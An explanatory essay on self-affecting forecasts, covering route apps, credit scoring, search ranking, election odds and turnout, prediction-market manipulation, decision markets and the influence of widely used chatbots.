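Route guidance is the most like a market. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a highway, where the trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, or a side road, where it takes 14 minutes plus one for every 100 cars. With 500 cars on each, the highway takes 15 minutes and the side road 19, so an app recommends the highway. If 20 percent of the drivers on each road follow the app, the highway gets 600 cars. The highway then takes 16 minutes and the side road 18, so the advice was right. If 80 percent follow it, the highway gets 900 cars and the advice was wrong, because the highway now takes 19 minutes and the side road 15.

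The app's forecast fails when too many people follow it, as with a trading signal, and anyone who notices can save four minutes by taking the other road. The app can also correct itself faster than a journal can, because it gets traffic data within minutes and can send different users different ways. Drivers have no such incentive to reduce harm to other people, such as noise on the side road.

Errors in credit scores can last much longer. Suppose a bank rejects everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20 percent, and its model assigns 25 percent to a group whose true risk is 8 percent. Because the bank never lends to these people, it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. A rival could profit by lending to them, much as an arbitrageur profits from a mispriced asset, but only if it uses a different model. If the bank instead lends to them at a high interest rate,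 the higher payments may cause some defaults and partly confirm its forecast, as a low credit rating can.

### How far can a platform move its users?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change its users' behavior through its predictions:

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),\, z_f(u))\bigr]$$

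Here *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) is what she would do if the firm switched to predictor *f*, and dist is the size of the difference. The firm's *performative power* is the average change across its *n* users under the available predictor that would change their behavior most. If that predictor would make half of a video site's users watch 20 minutes more a day and leave the rest unaffected, the site's performative power over viewing time is 10 minutes a day.

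The firm's performative power, *P*, limits what it can gain by steering. If the firm fits a model to past data, its performative risk is at most 4*LP* above the lowest possible, where *L* is the most that the error can change per unit of change in behavior, so a firm with little performative power might as well concentrate on learning.

Hardt and colleagues also analyze a model in which people change their traits to earn a better rating. Nobody spends more on this than the extra value the service offers them over their next-best option. A video maker who would gain $500 from a recommendation on one site, and could earn $400 elsewhere, will spend at most $100 to get the recommendation. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero. That result assumes users always switch to the better offer, which few real users do.

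An investigator can put a lower bound on performative power by measuring the effect of a single change. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*, which takes its title from MacKenzie's book. They recruited 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before displaying them. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google, and the researchers analyzed 45,625 of them.

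Google's top result got 43 percent of clicks in its usual place, 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place and about 16 percent when it moved it down two. On the roughly 3 percent of searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and putting ads and boxes on the page reduced its clicks by 66 percent. The researchers chose these changes because of a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring Google's shopping service, partly by demoting rivals, often by several places.

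Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so a model retrained on those clicks would tend to keep the order it started with. The researchers describe all the orders they tried as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did there. In a market, a bad ranking of stocks would give traders a reason to bet against it, but search users make no comparable profit by clicking on a lower result.

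The volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally, and clicks don't show whether they found what they wanted. The experiment also made only small changes, which users in an early test didn't seem to notice. The European Commission's experiment on Bing ended after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse. What users will tolerate therefore puts some limit on how much a search engine can change its results.

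### Do published odds change elections?

An election forecast can help the leading candidate if voters like to back a winner, or hurt her if her supporters stay home because the race looks settled. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, tested for the first effect in opinions about policy. They told 234 Americans what percentage of the public supported each of three policies, choosing the percentages at random. Raising the percentage from 20 to 80 increased participants' own support by about 8 points. At that rate, a poll that overstated support by 10 points would raise real support by about 1.4 points, far too little to make the poll accurate. The effect was statistically significant only for free trade, on which many people had no firm view.

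In an early version of the study, the researchers also told some people the probability that a policy would pass, and this had no effect on their attitudes. That result is weak evidence that probabilities don't affect attitudes, because the published paper reports only the results for polls and leaves prediction-market prices for later research.

Probabilities may have more effect on whether people vote. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 people a forecast for an invented Senate race. In their example, an expected 55 percent of the vote meant an 87 percent chance of winning. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote, and those who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6 percent, a landslide.

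The researchers then had 1,171 people play an election game for money. Each player gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it lost. She could pay $1 to vote, which improved her team's chances. Moving the odds from 50 to 70 percent lowered voting by 3.4 percent, and moving them from 50 to 90 percent lowered it by 6.9 percent. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

Experiments in real elections have found smaller effects. Before the 2010 elections for governor, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed voters either the closest or the most lopsided recent poll (*One in a Million*, 2017). The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not whether they voted. In 2014 the researchers mailed postcards with similar information to about 80,000 households, and the results rule out the closer poll raising turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points. Neither experiment tested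 win probabilities, and some recipients surely didn't read the postcards.

The largest effects come from France, where some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland were published. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, estimate that knowing the exit poll results lowered turnout in those territories by about 11 percentage points. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* found a drop of 3 to 4 points after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls while France was still voting. In Britain, Alabrese and Fetzer (2024), in *Opinion Polls, Turnout and the Demand for Safe Seats*, found that polls predicting a one-sided national result reduced turnout most in places where the local race also looked safe.

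These results are consistent if people stay home mainly when they think the outcome is settled, since an exit poll leaves much less doubt than a poll taken weeks earlier. The game probably overstates the effect of ordinary forecasts because it leaves out civic duty and pressure from friends. Even so, small effects can matter if they affect only one candidate's supporters. If two candidates have equally many supporters and turnout is 60 percent for one and 59 percent for the other, the first wins by 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.2 points by which Hillary Clinton lost Michigan in 2016.

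### When the odds become news

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents roughly means a 30 percent chance. Trading on the two largest American sites, Kalshi and Polymarket, doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). Political markets also grew. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted markets on 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election in November 2026. In 2024, Polymarket covered 16 percent of races and Kalshi 9 percent.

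CNN now includes Kalshi's prices in its news coverage. *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters* (Bashir, 2026) reports a poll for the investment firm Paradigm in which 19 percent of likely voters looked at odds without betting. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that prices affect elections less by persuading voters than by giving journalists and party leaders a shared idea of who can win. For example, if donors expect one another to abandon a candidate whose price has fallen, each has a reason to leave first, as in a bank run.

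The price can depend on another forecast. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House because of an error in how its model used partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues point out that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50 percent soon afterward, and that US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders could see the same vote counts, so some may have made the same mistake on their own.

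A price can also reflect very few opinions. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that 1 percent of accounts made 68 percent of the trades by value in Polymarket's congressional markets, and that ten accounts made 17 percent. AI traders could make this harder to notice, since accounts that run the same language model can look like many independent traders.

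Prices are harder to move in large markets. *When Predictions Become News* estimates that moving JD Vance's price in the 2028 presidential market from 30 to 33 cents would have cost a little more than $30,000 in December 2025, and that other traders would probably have reversed the change at once. (The author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi.) Moving the price in a little-traded Senate race would have cost far less. This is consistent with the experiment on Manifold, where random bets still affected thinly traded prices after 60 days.

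A large bet can move a market's odds without being manipulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. But the trader had commissioned his own polls and seems to have bet to make money.

### Bettors who can change the result

Some bettors can profit by influencing the outcome or its official record, rather than the price. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* describes an allegation that a staff member changed a map of the war in Ukraine just before a market closed, so that Russia appeared to have captured a city. More than $1.3 million was at stake, and some users may have made profits of over 33,000 percent. French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors to win a $119 bet that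 made a profit of $21,398.

Both alleged schemes targeted a single map or instrument, which is much easier to change than a war or the weather. Traders also considered the outcomes very unlikely. The French bettor paid about half a cent for each dollar of potential winnings.

Other outcomes depend on what one person says. In October 2025 the chief executive of Coinbase, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet he would or wouldn't say. Bettors can also pressure whoever decides the outcome. Gamblers sent death threats to a journalist over a report on an Iranian missile attack on Israel, according to social scientists writing in Fortune (2026).

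Elections have many more participants, but a few officials handle the votes. Fortune (2026) reports that the elections director of Delaware County, in suburban Philadelphia, asked for his office's policies to cover prediction-market trading. Wisconsin makes it a felony to vote in an election after betting on its outcome, according to Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting*. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding a large election, so the law makes more sense for officials and candidates than for ordinary bettors.

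### Why a market on a decision can mislead

Some people want to use these markets to make decisions. A company could open one market on its share price if it replaces its chief executive and another on its share price if it keeps her, and cancel the bets on whichever option it rejects. It could compare the two prices to decide, but the worse option can have the higher price.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the company is in hidden trouble, and a new chief executive would do better in either case.

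| | In trouble (30%) | Healthy (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share price if the board keeps her | $60 | $100 |
| Share price if the board replaces her | $70 | $105 |

Traders expect the board to replace the chief executive only if a private audit finds trouble, so they price the shares at $70 if she goes and $100 if she stays. Both prices are accurate forecasts. But a shareholder who compares them will think that replacing her costs $30 a share, even though it would add $10 if the company is in trouble and $5 if it is healthy.

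The board could promise to ignore the audit and follow the market. It would then cancel every bet on the option it rejected, so traders who had mispriced that option would lose nothing, just as the dishonest forecaster lost nothing because the manager never tried project A.

Choosing at random would solve both problems. If the bets counted only when the board decided by coin flip, the shares would trade at $94.50 with a new chief executive and $88 with the old one, and the $6.50 difference would be the true average benefit. Few boards would hire a chief executive this way, but they could decide by coin flip in one case out of a hundred and cancel the other bets. Traders would then have little reason to study the question.

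An AI model trained on past decisions can lead to the same mistake outside markets. If hospitals give intensive treatment mainly to the sickest patients, a model may correctly predict more deaths among people who receive it than among those who don't. A doctor who concludes that the treatment causes the extra deaths will withhold it from patients it would help.

### What changes when everyone asks the same chatbot?

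People who follow a chatbot's advice can make that advice worse or better, depending on the question. If it recommends a quiet beach, they make the beach less quiet, but if it recommends a messaging app, they make the app more useful. A chatbot's errors are also harder to find than errors in a share price, because nobody sees all its answers and a user who takes its advice about a career never learns how the alternative would have gone.

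Suppose a billion people use one chatbot, and one in 10,000 asks it for a quiet village to visit in June. If they all get the same answer, 100,000 visitors arrive. With ten equally popular chatbots that name different villages, each village gets 10,000. Each answer is then more accurate, even though no chatbot has better information about the villages.

Hardt and colleagues show a similar result in the theory of performative power. When many firms with equal shares of users each try to minimize their own error, the outcome approaches a performatively stable one, because no firm can gain much by steering. If the firms act together, they have the power of a monopoly and choose the performatively optimal outcome, which may be very different. In the earlier biased-coin example, the optimal forecast was an exaggeration. Companies that all license one model could come close to acting together without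 any agreement, because one update to the model would reach all their users.

One advantage of concentration is that a company with most of the users sees more of the effects of its own advice. It can measure them by varying its answers at random, as the search experiment did. A small company can't learn from its own users what happens when nearly everyone follows the same advice. But outsiders would have to rely on the large company to run the tests and publish the results, or measure its influence themselves with tools like the browser extension.

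### Are markets too unusual to learn from?

A skeptic could say that we can learn little about AI forecasts outside markets from the record of trading signals, because markets pay people to correct errors and search engines don't. On this view, markets are the exception, and we shouldn't expect feedback to run in the same direction elsewhere.

The skeptic is right about the direction, and nobody should apply a decay of 58 percent to a recommendation system. But feedback is hard to detect whether or not anyone profits. Data from before a forecast's release can't show how traders or drivers will react to it, and a trial with a fifth of the drivers would have made the navigation app look reliable. Some market errors, such as those behind the strongest accounting ratios, lasted for decades even though the rewards for correction are unusually large in markets, so errors that nobody profits from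 correcting could easily last longer.

Sudden collapses like the one among quant funds in August 2007 may be rarer outside finance, where debt seldom forces people to act at the same time. A traveler who finds a village crowded, for example, can go home. A shared forecast poses a danger closer to that of 2007 if it leads people to seek something that can run out, such as fuel before a storm, because each person who acts gives the others a reason to hurry.
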